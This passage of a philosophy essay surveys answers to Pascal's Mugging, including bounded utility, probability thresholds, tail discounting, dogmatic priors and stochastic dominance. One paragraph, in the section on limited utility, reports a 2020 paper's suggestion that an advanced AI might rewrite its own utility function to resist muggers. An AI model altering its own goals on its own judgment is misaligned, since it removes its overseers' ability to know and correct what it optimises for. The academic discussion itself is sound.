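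To resist threats as well, he needs a lower limit. He could give *m* days of misery a utility of −*m*/(*m* + 10⁶), which never falls below −1.

### The argument from the axioms

Limiting utility would be ad hoc if the only reason for it were to avoid the mugging, but theorists had other reasons long before anyone wrote about it. *Tiny probabilities of great value* notes that the standard sets of axioms for expected utility typically require utility to be bounded.

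Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions don't by themselves require a limit on utility. Hájek and Jackson point out that continuity, one of the four, is consistent with unbounded utility. The post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't prove that an agent will maximise expected utility when a gamble has infinitely many outcomes. Unbounded utility causes trouble when we apply the conditions to such gambles.

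If an agent's utility has no upper limit, someone could offer her a St Petersburg game with prizes in units of utility. A shortened game that pays nothing if the first *N* flips all land tails has an expected utility of *N*. The full game never pays less than the shortened one and sometimes pays more, so it is better. Since this is true for every *N*, the full game is better than any finite prize.

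Suppose a prize is worth 1. By continuity, there must be some probability *q* such that a *q* chance of playing the full game, and otherwise nothing, is as good as getting this prize for certain. One in a million is too high, because a one in a million chance of playing even a two-million-flip game is worth 2. Any smaller positive *q* is also too high, because we can compare it with a longer game. If *q* is zero, the agent gets nothing, which is worse than the prize. No value of *q* works, so an agent who can compare all such gambles and meets the other conditions can't have unbounded utility. Bounded utility avoids the problem because the prizes can't keep doubling in value.

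*Utility need not be bounded*, a post on LessWrong, faults the axioms instead. It revises the statistician Leonard Savage's system to treat infinite games differently. The revised system allows every preference that Savage's axioms allow, along with some that have unbounded utility. The post also mentions an existing exception, the system named after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker.

Under de Blanc's assumptions, an agent with unbounded utility faces an expected utility that doesn't converge whenever she tries something new. Infinite games are therefore not confined to imaginary casinos, which makes it harder to give them special treatment. She needs another way to compare gambles with infinitely many outcomes, while an agent with bounded utility can still compare them by their expected utilities.

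### A trip to Long Beach

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) offer a different argument against preferences that give rise to the St Petersburg game. They don't rely on continuity, which they regard as a mathematical convenience rather than a requirement of rationality.

In their example, Lin values every extra dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game that hasn't been played. A man in Long Beach offers her $100 plus his ticket for a separate game in exchange for hers. The round trip costs $50, less than the $100 he is offering, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that his coin first landed heads on the fourth flip, which makes his ticket worth $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she won't swap it for $116. She goes home with the same ticket and $50 less. She would have refused whatever the result, since every possible prize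 is finite.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if you would prefer one option to another after learning any possible answer to a question, you should prefer it before you learn the answer, even if there are infinitely many possible answers. Lin would prefer her own ticket to the man's whatever she learned about his game, but she would prefer his ticket to hers whatever she learned about her own game. The principle therefore implies that each ticket is better than the other.

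Savage's original Sure Thing Principle, which is central to expected-utility theory, covers questions with finitely many answers. Russell and Isaacs argue that some of the best reasons for accepting it also support the infinite version. People who violate either version will sometimes pay to avoid learning something, or ignore advice from a friend who shares their goals and knows more than they do. Suppose a friend who had seen the result of the man's game told Lin to stay at home. She would set off anyway, because she knows that her friend would give the same advice whatever the result. Some philosophers deny that a series of sensible choices can be irrational as a whole, but Russell and Isaacs reply that this view undermines the finite principle just as much.

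This is a strong argument that a limit isn't ad hoc, because it doesn't rely on any claim about muggers and uses principles that most supporters of expected utility already accept. But it doesn't establish the kind of bound that protects Pascal. Russell and Isaacs derive a condition called Limitedness, which rules out endless sequences of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a fixed baseline. Limitedness still permits one thing to be infinitely better than another. Their character Maggie likes the aquarium infinitely more than the park, so she would give up a certain trip to the park for any chance of going to the aquarium, however small. Her preferences satisfy Limitedness, yet a mugger who promised her the aquarium could take away all her trips to the park. To rule out preferences like hers, we have to restore the continuity assumption.

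Russell and Isaacs also have doubts about their own conclusion. In an example they discuss from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Methuselah says he would prefer any nonzero chance of extra years of life to a dollar, as long as the number of years is large enough. His preferences seem sensible, but someone could use them to construct a St Petersburg game and get him into the same trouble as Lin. Russell and Isaacs admit that they are "not sure what to think". They find such examples even more troubling when the prize is saving large numbers of people.

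### Where should the limit be?

The axioms imply a limit on utility but don't determine what it is. Pascal's function contains the number 10⁶, which he could replace with any other positive number *K*. The table shows how the choice of *K* would affect him if he had 10,000 days left.

| *K* | Smallest chance at which some promise is worth a day | Value of the last day of a 30,000-day life, compared with the first |
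|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1 in 20,000 | 6 per cent |
| 10⁶ | about 1 in a million | 94 per cent |
| 10¹² | about 1 in a trillion | almost 100 per cent |
| 10²⁰ | about 1 in 10²⁰ | almost 100 per cent |

If *K* is 10⁴, Pascal becomes very cautious about ordinary risks to his life. If it is 10²⁰, the mugger's original offer of 10¹⁸ days is worth 99 times the price of the wallet, so Pascal pays. *Tiny probabilities of great value* likewise warns that a very high limit can still lead to choices that seem fanatical.

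Pascal doesn't need an exact limit, since any limit from a million to a trillion would let him refuse Bostrom's mugger and live normally. But he needs a reason to set it in that range. If he does so because he gives the mugger a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, his choice is still ad hoc, even though he has good reasons to have some limit.

Every choice of *K* also makes him timid at some point. With *K* at 10⁶, a guaranteed 10⁹ days has a utility of about 0.999, so he would turn down a 0.998 chance of any longer life. A higher *K* only moves this problem to longer lives.

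The same caution appears in choices without extreme probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. You can increase the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if you accept one more second of misery on tails. Someone who is close enough to the limit at 10¹⁰ years will decline. Pascal's function isn't quite as extreme, but he would decline if he had to accept seven more hours of misery instead of one more second.

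The shape of the function matters as well as the height of the limit. Pascal could use 1 − e^(−*n*/10⁶) instead, where e is about 2.718. He would treat muggers and everyday risks much as he did with his first function. But once he had 10⁹ days for certain, he would refuse any gamble on a longer life if the risk of losing them was more than about 10⁻⁴³⁴. With his first function, he would accept a risk of almost one in a thousand. Both functions satisfy the axioms, so he needs another reason to choose between them.

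### Limited value or limited utility?

Beckstead and Thomas consider two ways to explain the limit. One is that value itself is limited, so that 10³⁰ happy days are hardly better than 10¹⁸. The other is that value is unlimited, but the utility an agent uses to make choices is limited.

Someone who gives the first explanation has to say why extra days stop adding value. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become tedious, which might explain a limit on the value of one's own life, though it may not apply to the happy days the mugger promised. A limit on the value of helping others is much harder to explain, because the last of 10²⁰ people you save has as much to lose as the first. Beckstead and Thomas point out that caring about equality or giving priority to the worst off doesn't automatically create a limit.

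Limits on how bad things can be are even less plausible, since another year of misery doesn't seem less bad because many others came before it. If Pascal assigns *m* days of misery a utility of −*m*/(*m* + 10⁶), he will prefer a 0.998 chance of 10¹⁰⁰ days of misery to the certainty of 10⁹ days.

Russell and Isaacs give a good reason to distrust any feeling that 10³⁰ days would be no better than 10¹⁸. They cite an experiment in which people were willing to pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000, though few of them would say that the other 18,000 birds were worthless. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online defence of bounded utility, offers several examples meant to make the idea appealing, but no argument that its author finds properly satisfying.

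An agent who gives the second explanation can agree that 10³⁰ days are a trillion times as good as 10¹⁸. She treats them as almost equal when she compares gambles because she is averse to risk. She has to defend this aversion, which must be extreme. If her utility were the square root of the number of days, for example, she would be averse to risk, but her utility would have no limit, and a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10⁴⁰ days would still be worth far more to her than the wallet.

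Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, the main rival account of risk aversion, doesn't help. On this theory, a cautious agent gives less weight to the chance of a good outcome. She might square each probability, for example, so that a 10⁻¹⁶ chance counts as 10⁻³². If her utility is unbounded, the mugger only has to promise 10³⁴ days instead of 10¹⁸.

The agent could also say that her utility function just describes her preferences and needs no further defence. That is a respectable view on von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach. But if her utility is bounded only because she would refuse every offer like the mugger's, the bound can't also be her reason for refusing. She can still use it to show that her refusal is consistent with her other choices, which an agent who relied on the pattern-matching rule couldn't do.

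An agent with unbounded utility can't easily justify switching to a bounded function. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an advanced AI might rewrite its utility function to become immune to Pascal's Mugging. But it argues that a rational AI would do so only if it expected better results by the standards of its current function. Usually, this would require other agents to observe the change and respond to it. As with refusal policies, this might justify the change as a defence against threats, but not against promises of a reward.

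### Lives in another galaxy

If an agent's utility depends on all the happy lives in the universe, lives she can't affect may bring her utility close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas show that this can lead her to make very strange choices.

Suppose her utility for *N* happy lives is *N*/(*N* + 10¹⁰), and she can choose one of two projects. The first will create 10³⁵ happy lives if a coin lands heads. The second will create 10²³ happy lives if it succeeds, but it can succeed only if the coin lands tails, and its overall chance of success is one in two trillion. The first would create a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, so it seems obviously better.

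But suppose that if the coin lands heads, a distant galaxy will also contain 10²³ happy lives, whatever she does. Her utility on heads is then so close to the limit that the first project can add only about 10⁻¹³. Since heads has a probability of ½, the project's expected gain is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The second project adds almost a full unit of utility if it succeeds, so its expected gain is about 5 × 10⁻¹³, ten times as much. She therefore chooses the second project because of people whom neither project would affect. Hayden Wilkinson's Egyptology objection is similar, but concerns people who lived in the distant past.

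The exponential function removes some of this dependence. If she knows how many distant lives there are, including them multiplies all the differences in utility between her options by the same factor, so her ranking stays the same. Her ranking also stays the same if she is unsure of the number, as long as the number is independent of the results of her choice. But in the example, the distant lives and the success of both projects depend on the same coin, so the exponential function doesn't help.

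She could instead apply the limit only to the difference she makes. The distant lives would then no longer affect the calculation, but her verdicts would depend on how she divided her work. With Pascal's original function, one project that added a billion happy days would be worth 0.999. A thousand projects that each added a million days would be worth 0.5 each, or 500 in total, although they would add the same number of days. This closely resembles the problem of description that Beckstead and Thomas raised for probability discounting.

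### Mugging an agent near her limit

An agent who is close to the limit may also give too much weight to unlikely stories in which she is far from it. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the people of Utopia have excellent lives, and their historians report that past generations did too. A few conspiracy theorists believe that someone forged the records to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are accurate, as they almost certainly are. Another would benefit a few people, and only if the theory is true. If the past was good, Utopia is so near the limit that helping everyone adds almost nothing. An agent with bounded utility might therefore choose the second policy.

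A mugger can exploit this. Suppose a woman uses Pascal's original function and has excellent evidence that she will live for another 10¹² happy days. Losing one of them would lower her utility by only about 10⁻¹⁸. The mugger tells her that the evidence is fake and that she has 10,000 days left, but says he will give her a million more in exchange for her wallet, which is worth one happy day to her. If he is right, the extra days will raise her utility by about 0.49. She thinks there is a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that he is right and will keep his word, so the offer adds about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ to her expected utility. That is about fifty times what she would lose by giving up the wallet, so she hands it over.

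The limit on her utility makes her accept the mugger's offer, even though the mugger promises only a million days. Someone who valued every day equally would have refused, because a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of a million days is worth far less than one day.

Pascal is safe from this version of the mugging as long as he is confident that he has only about 10,000 days left, because his wallet is still worth 10⁻⁶ to him. The danger is greater for someone who cares about every happy life in the universe and believes there are already a great many. The woman with 10¹² days would be more vulnerable under the exponential function. Her wallet would be worth less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ to her, so she would pay after hearing almost any story about fake evidence.

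## Can very small probabilities be ignored on principle?

A limit on utility restricts what the mugger can offer. An agent can instead leave her utilities unlimited and adopt probability discounting, which treats the chance that he will deliver as zero if it falls below some threshold. Unlike the pattern-matching rule, this policy applies to every decision, and the agent always calculates, judging how small a probability is rather than whether an offer looks like a trick.

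### Bernoulli, Smith and Monton

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this policy in 1714 as an answer to the St Petersburg game. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, quotes his remark that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", although they can add a great deal to the expectation. She calls the simplest version naive discounting. It has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold.
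2. For each option, cross out every outcome whose probability is below the threshold.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose Pascal ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 in 2 quadrillion. If he pays the mugger, he has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of 10¹⁸ happy days, and otherwise he loses his wallet for nothing. He ignores the happy days and treats paying as a certain loss of 1 Util, so he refuses. Promising 3^^^^3 days instead doesn't help the mugger, because Pascal ignores the reward however large it is. Pascal can still think that the man might be honest and that utility has no limit. He gives up only the premise that a rational agent always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

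In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), Nicholas J. J. Smith argues that a rational person may ignore outcomes of sufficiently low probability but doesn't have to. He wanted a way to value the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg game with both wins and losses. Its expected total depends on the order in which you add them. If you leave out the least likely outcomes, finitely many remain, and their total is the same in any order. This reason for discounting is independent of Pascal's Mugging. But Kosonen notes that Smith's threshold might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the mugger's offer has only two.

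Bradley Monton thinks we must discount very small probabilities. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), he argues that people who maximise expected utility will sometimes, with high probability, needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". His explanation, quoted in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, is that we live only once, so we have good reason to avoid an action that will probably make our life go badly, even if it has the highest expected utility.

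Monton's reason applies well to someone who makes 50,000 trades with the devil, but less well to someone who hands over a single wallet, since that won't ruin her life. It also supports caution about gambles whose probabilities nobody would call negligible. In an example from Rethink Priorities, you choose between 990 units of value for certain and a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining a million units and otherwise a loss of 10. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value, 990.01, but taking the certain 990 seems reasonable if you can choose only once, even if you don't treat 1 in 1,000 as zero. So Monton's reason supports avoiding likely losses, but it doesn't show where to set a threshold for ignoring probabilities.

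### Choosing a number

The naturalist Buffon put the threshold for ignoring a probability at 1 in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die in the next day, which reasonable people usually ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. By his figures, this was the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within 24 hours, and he thought it wouldn't worry anyone. Monton thinks people can choose their own thresholds, within reason. His is 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row.

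The table compares these thresholds with the 1 in 10³⁰ that Schwitzgebel used as an illustration. An 8 in a million risk of serious injury is roughly the risk of crossing a road once without looking.

| Threshold | Value of the St Petersburg game | Does an 8 in a million risk count? | Does the mugger's 10⁻¹⁶ chance count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | $13 | No | No |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | $17 | Yes | No |
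| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | $50 | Yes | No |
| 1 in 10³⁰ (Schwitzgebel) | $99 | Yes | Yes |

Buffon and Condorcet based their figures on risks that sensible people ignore, so the figures have some support independent of gambling puzzles. But people may ignore those risks only because they can do little about them on a given day. A daily risk of death of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 3.6 per cent a year, and a man of 56 who always ignored it would never make a will.

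Bostrom's Pascal keeps his wallet under Monton's threshold, but only narrowly. He thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the man is an Operator, which is above the threshold. The chance that the man will deliver what he promises falls below it only because Pascal also doubts that an Operator would keep his word.

Kosonen, like Beckstead and Thomas, argues that no threshold rules out all the objectionable choices and nothing else. If an agent with unbounded utility sets her threshold just below 1 in 2 quadrillion, she will still give up any sure good for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of something good enough. That seems hardly less fanatical than doing so for a slightly smaller chance. A vague threshold would make the change less abrupt, but she would still be fanatical about every probability clearly above it.

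### A risk by the century and by the minute

The EA Forum's reference page *Pascal's Mugging* points out that a 1 per cent risk of human extinction per century is also a risk of about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. An agent who ignores probabilities below one in a billion has to take this risk seriously when she thinks about the century and ignore it when she thinks about the next minute.

Suppose a machine costs one cent a minute to run and removes the risk while it is running. An agent who decides now for the whole century compares a 1 per cent chance of extinction with a bill of about $526,000, and she pays. If she decides again every minute, she treats each minute's risk as zero and doesn't pay, even though the overall danger and the total cost are the same.

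In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), Yoaav Isaacs argues against discounting small probabilities, partly by considering choices people make over time. According to Kaczmarek, Isaacs objects that people who ignore small enough probabilities will pass up long shots worth taking and accept enormous risks for almost no reward. Suppose a button gives you a penny but has a 1 in 2 million chance of killing you. If your threshold is one in a million, you will press it whenever you can. Two million presses would earn you $20,000, but your chance of surviving them is only about 37 per cent. If the button might kill everyone on Earth instead, even one press would be reckless.

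According to Kosonen, Smith and Monton both reply that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. This is a sensible response to the machine and to repeated presses of the button, but it doesn't help with a single press. It can also bring the mugger's reward back into the calculation. Suppose Pascal expects to meet six muggers like Bostrom's, each with an independent 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise. The chance that at least one of them does is about 6 in 10 quadrillion, which is above Monton's threshold of 5 in 10 quadrillion. If Pascal evaluates the six offers together, he should plan to pay all six muggers. To avoid this, Monton would have to explain why six button presses should be evaluated together but six muggings shouldn't.

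The same problem arises when many people each make one choice. Rethink Priorities discusses an example from Chappell in which an asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth. A billion people could each fire a missile that has a one in a billion chance of stopping it. If everyone fires and the chances are independent, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one missile will stop the asteroid. But if everyone ignores probabilities below one in 100 million, nobody will think firing is worthwhile.

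People could instead consider what the group can achieve, but Kosonen points out that whether you should fire would then depend on how many others had missiles, even if they were far away and you couldn't influence them. She also describes a man who fires a gun into the air above a crowd. Everyone enjoys the excitement, and each person's risk of injury is small enough to ignore. Discounting those risks implies that the shot is good for each person, although the bullet will probably hit somebody.

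Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold also makes a choice depend on how finely its outcomes are divided. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, a 50% chance of ten more happy years is ignored if someone distinguishes so many versions of those years that each one's probability falls below the threshold. Counting outcomes as the same if the agent values them equally fixes this example, but it doesn't help in a game described by Pruss (2022). You receive *K* dollars, where *K* is a random whole number between −1 and some large number *N*. You should play, because you can lose at most a dollar and will probably win a lot. But if *N* is large enough, the probability of each amount is below your threshold, so you have to ignore every outcome.

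Pruss considers a more charitable reading, on which you cross out unlikely outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold. He objects that this doesn't specify which outcomes to cross out. You could start with the smallest amounts or the largest, and the game would have a different value in each case.

### Repairing the rule

Naive discounting also goes wrong when one option is plainly better than another. Suppose a free lottery ticket pays $1 million in a very unlikely state of the world and nothing otherwise. An agent who ignores the prize because it is so unlikely is indifferent between taking the ticket and leaving it, although taking it is never worse and might be better.

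She could break ties by comparing the options' expected utilities without discounting, and she would then take the ticket. But Rethink Priorities asks why she should use the small probabilities only in ties. Suppose she can have one of two free missile launchers, one with a one in a billion chance of stopping an asteroid and the other with a one in 2 billion chance. If the difference between those chances is a good reason to choose the better launcher, it is unclear why she should ignore a one in a billion chance when the alternative is to do nothing.

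With more than two states, she may even prefer the worse option. In an example from Kosonen, the threshold is an implausibly high 3 per cent, to keep the numbers simple, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility:

| | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B pays $90 more than A in State 2 and the same in every other state. But the agent ignores the $100 prize in both options, since its probability is 1 per cent with A and 2 per cent with B. That leaves A with a 50 per cent chance of $10 and a 49 per cent chance of nothing, so its value is $5 ÷ 0.99, or about $5.05. B has a 49 per cent chance of $10 and a 49 per cent chance of nothing, so its value is $5. The agent chooses A because its smaller prize in State 2 keeps that state from being ignored.

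Another version ignores unlikely states instead of unlikely outcomes. It gives the right answer here, but Kosonen shows that it can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is 2 per cent. Ticket A pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2. Ticket B always pays $10. Ticket C pays $1,000 if the number is 1, and $1 otherwise.

The agent prefers A to B because a 2 per cent chance of $1,000 is just large enough to count and is worth $20. She prefers B to C because she ignores the 1 per cent chance of C's big prize. But when she compares C with A, she has to treat the numbers 1 and 2 as separate states, because the tickets differ on 2 but not on 1. Each state has a probability of only 1 per cent, so she ignores both. C then pays $1 and A pays nothing, so she prefers C to A. Her preferences form a cycle, so the dean who sold professorships could take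 her money in the same way.

Kosonen finds tail discounting, a version that Beckstead and Thomas also discuss, more plausible. The agent lists an option's outcomes from worst to best, removes a slice of probability equal to the threshold from each end, and calculates the option's value from the rest. In the example with four states, she removes the best and worst 3 per cent of each option. This removes all the $100 prizes and some of the $10 and $0 outcomes, leaving both options with a value of about 5.1. She breaks the tie by their ordinary expected utilities, which are 6 for A and 6.9 for B, and correctly chooses B.

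Tail discounting also resolves Pruss's question about which outcomes to cross out. In his game, the agent removes only the smallest and largest amounts and keeps everything in between. Bostrom's mugger still fails, because his reward is at the top of Pascal's list.

But the reward may not be at the top of everyone's list. Suppose a woman thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that she will go to a heaven with 10²⁰ happy days. The mugger's 10¹⁸ days come below heaven on her list, so she doesn't remove them, and she pays. She could avoid this by removing only very unlikely *changes* to what she would have had anyway. But Kosonen notes that an agent who does this must sometimes prefer an option that is less likely to reach some level of value and no more likely to reach any other.

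### The money pump that remains

*Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* also says that tail discounting solves the problems of dominated options and finely divided outcomes, but warns that an agent who adopts it is still open to a money pump. This is because tail discounting violates independence, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition on mixed gambles. Mixing can bring a probability below the threshold, so a gamble that is worth a great deal by itself can become worthless as part of a larger one.

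Suppose a woman's threshold is one in a million. A dealer is about to toss a coin twice, and she holds a ticket that gives her one happy day if it lands heads both times. If it does, he will offer to swap the ticket for a 2 in a million chance of 10 million happy days. She knows she will accept, because that chance is above her threshold and will be worth about ten days to her even after she removes the best and worst millionth of the outcomes.

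But before the tosses, her chance of getting the 10 million days through this swap is only 1 in 2 million. She treats that chance as zero, so she thinks the swap would give up her one in four chance of a happy day for nothing. She therefore pays the dealer a small fee to cancel his later offer. She could have waited and kept the ticket for free by declining the swap when he offered it.

She could decide in advance to decline and then keep to her plan, but Gustafsson rejects this kind of resolve as an answer to money pumps. Fanatics can be money-pumped too, but that requires a game with infinitely many possible prizes, while this pump requires only a coin and a dealer with a good prize.

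### Once in a lifetime

These repairs change what the agent removes, but they don't tell her what the threshold should be. In 2015, Kaj Sotala tried to derive it from the long-run defence of expected utility, which is that repeated bets tend to yield their average payoff. In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, he imagines that someone offers to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, with a 10⁻²¹ chance of success. Even if you accepted one such deal every second for 60 years, or about 1.9 billion deals, the chance that none of them succeeded would be 0.999999999998. He concludes that this defence doesn't apply here.

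His first proposal is to multiply a probability by the number of such deals you could make in your life, and ignore it if the result is less than one. This still allows some long shots. In his example, you have 1,000 units of time and three possible actions:

| Action | Time it takes | Chance of paying off | Expected number of payoffs | Expected utility each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 unit | 1 in 3 | 333 | 2 |
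| B | 3 units | 1 in 100 trillion | about 3 in a trillion | unimaginably large |
| C | 5 units | 1 in 100 | 2 | 20 |

You ignore B because you expect it to pay off far less than once. Choosing C every time has a total expected utility of 4,000, compared with 2,000 for A, so you choose C even though it usually fails.

Sotala admits that a threshold of one expected occurrence is probably too strict, because people would then have no reason to wear seat belts. He considers lowering it, perhaps to a thousandth of an occurrence, to suit a person's attitude to risk, but says he doesn't know how to choose the figure objectively. A commenter replied that lowering it would get rid of the mugging "by fiat". The commenter added that if an unhealthy diet gives you a one in a million chance of each of a million diseases, under this rule you would ignore each disease separately but worry about falling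 ill. Commenters also objected that how you live your whole life could depend on whether a terrible event happens every 79.99 years or every 80.01. The change could be more gradual, since nobody knows exactly how long they will live.

One commenter proposed a less arbitrary threshold, the one that gives you the best median outcome over your life. But most houses never burn down, so the median homeowner is richer without fire insurance. Choosing policies by their median outcome could therefore rule out some ordinary precautions that a good rule should allow.

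Sotala's starting point has support apart from the mugging, because repetition is one of the standard reasons for using expected utility. But an average becomes more reliable gradually as you repeat a bet, so this reason doesn't produce a cut-off. The threshold also depends on whose choices we count. Sotala asks whether the relevant lifetime is one person's or the whole species', and using the species' lifetime would make the threshold far lower. If he picks a threshold so that we still wear seat belts but ignore the mugger, the choice of number is ad hoc even though the idea behind it isn't.

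### Where the evidence gives out

Rethink Priorities proposes that an agent may sometimes ignore a small probability if she can't distinguish it from other small probabilities on her evidence. She can know the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row very precisely, because she knows how coins work. But she may not be able to judge whether the mugger's chance of delivering is nearer to 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻¹⁹. On this view, she should take the chance of 50 tails into account but may sometimes treat the mugger's chance as zero.

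The threshold would then vary with the evidence on each question, and the agent wouldn't have to choose a number to get the answer she wanted. This threshold is better supported than Buffon's or Monton's, but rounding down to zero is still a problem. Even if she can't tell 10⁻¹⁶ from 10⁻¹⁹, she still thinks the probability is above zero, and a large enough promise would make either figure a reason to pay. Vague evidence makes her estimate unreliable, but it doesn't by itself favour zero over some other tiny number.

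### What the agent knows to be false

In an unpublished paper, *Ignore Outlandish Possibilities*, Tomi Francis and Kosonen discuss using knowledge, instead of the size of a probability, to decide what to ignore. Before calculating, the agent sets aside every possibility she knows is false. She plausibly knows that the mugger won't give her a thousand quadrillion happy days, so she ignores his offer. She doesn't know that her house won't burn down or that it won't snow in Los Angeles next week, so she buys insurance and accepts the warlord's deal.

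This approach has support independent of Pascal's Mugging. People constantly act on what they know, and someone who knows that a shop is shut doesn't calculate the expected utility of going there. But it is unclear whether the approach avoids relying on the size of the probability. Many philosophers deny that you can know a lottery ticket will lose just because its chance of winning is tiny. If they are right, an agent can't set aside the devil's later tickets or the largest St Petersburg prizes, and she remains fanatical about them. Kosonen points out that if they are wrong, there must be some probability at which a belief becomes likely enough to count as knowledge, which is another threshold.

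Knowledge can also change in ways that allow a money pump. In Kosonen's example, Ticket A pays a great prize if you guess all seven lottery numbers, and Ticket B pays a modest prize if you guess at least five. Suppose you hold B, and you know that A will lose but don't know that B will. If you guess at least five numbers correctly, someone will offer you A in exchange for B. By then you would no longer know that A will lose, so you would accept. But you know now that A will lose, so you pay to prevent the offer, even though you could keep B for free by refusing the trade.

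The pump might fail if you can't know something without knowing that you know it. You would then either know that you won't guess five numbers, in which case both tickets are worthless, or not know that you won't guess seven, in which case ticket A is worth something too. Whether knowledge works this way is a further question in epistemology.

Kaczmarek's proposal also allows agents to ignore outlandish possibilities. He first considers measuring how far a possibility departs from the agent's model of the world, and letting her ignore anything beyond a certain distance. A world in which invisible goblins pull things to the ground would be very distant because its laws of nature would be different, even if daily life there were much the same.

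He rejects this version because people may be unsure which model is right. In his example, an agent gives 49 per cent of her confidence to each of two models and 2 per cent to a third. Each model predicts a different event, and she ignores events whose average distance is more than 100. The two main models' events each have an average distance of about 102, because each is very distant on the other model. The third event is moderately distant on both, so its average is about 98. She would therefore treat the third event as certain, although she gives only 2 per cent of her confidence to the model that predicts it.

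Kaczmarek's final version lets an agent ignore an event only if she hardly believes any of the models it fits and those models together receive a tiny share of her confidence. This gives the right answer about the snow and the spell, and it draws on an account of possible worlds that philosophers developed for other purposes. But she still has to decide how tiny the share must be, so there is still a threshold, which now applies to models of the world rather than to outcomes. Kaczmarek also permits her to ignore the mugger but doesn't require it, because he is reluctant to call someone irrational for taking a chance on magic.

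### The dogmatic proposal

The so-called dogmatic proposal is to change the probabilities instead of ignoring some of them. The agent gives each hypothesis a prior probability that falls in proportion to how much her actions could affect if it were true. She is therefore extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken, and if he claims infinite powers, she gives his claim a probability of zero.

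A rational agent's response to a long shot can depend on the argument for it. If someone says that she can't rule out an enormous benefit and so can't give it such a low probability, she can reply that she has no reason to give it a higher one. But if someone shows her good evidence that an action has a particular small chance of success, she can multiply that chance by the benefit as usual. Voting is therefore still reasonable, because models of elections support her small chance of deciding the result, while nothing comparable supports the mugger's figure.

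The obvious objection is that she chose her beliefs because she disliked the consequences of other beliefs. Kosonen similarly calls it ad hoc to avoid paradoxes by giving zero probability to ever meeting a St Petersburg game, because probabilities should respond to evidence and not to the trouble they would cause. She notes that some philosophers disagree.

Defenders of the dogmatic proposal compare it with Occam's razor. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If you began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely, you must still think the next toss is as likely to be tails as heads. You can learn from the coin only if you assumed at the start that some patterns were more likely than others. Justifying that assumption by past experience would be circular, but people accept it because they couldn't learn anything without it. Defenders argue that people may likewise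 accept a dogmatic prior because they need it to make sensible decisions.

The comparison shows that a prior can go beyond the evidence without being ad hoc. But people need Occam's razor for almost every belief they hold, while they need the dogmatic prior mainly for muggings and similar gambles, which an agent could refuse in other ways. Usefulness also does little to identify one correct prior. A critic pointed out that you could still learn from experience if you favoured simple hypotheses everywhere except in one strange case. Similarly, many priors would stop the mugger and leave the case for voting intact, and an agent who wants only those two results has no reason to prefer any one of them.

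## Can a weaker rule than expected utility keep its ordinary verdicts?

Thresholds, limits on utility and dogmatic priors all required someone to pick a figure, often with only the mugging itself as a guide. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, arrives at a threshold that nobody has to pick. He replaces the requirement to maximise expected utility with a much weaker principle that nearly every decision theorist accepts. By itself, this principle settles very little. But when an agent also considers how little she knows about the rest of the world, it requires her to take most of the sensible gambles that expected-utility reasoning favours, while still letting her turn down a sufficiently long shot.

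### Stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one level. In Tarsney's example, you can have one of two free tickets. The heads ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and the tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails.

| Chance of winning at least | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
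|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 | 1 |
| $1 | ½ | ½ |
| $2 | 0 | ½ |

The tails ticket dominates, even though you would do better with the heads ticket if the coin landed heads. It is hard to see how anyone could justify choosing the heads ticket. It might win you a dollar, but the tails ticket is just as likely to win you at least that much, and the two tickets are equally likely to pay nothing. An expected-utility maximiser never chooses a dominated option, and neither does someone who follows Buchak's risk-weighted theory.

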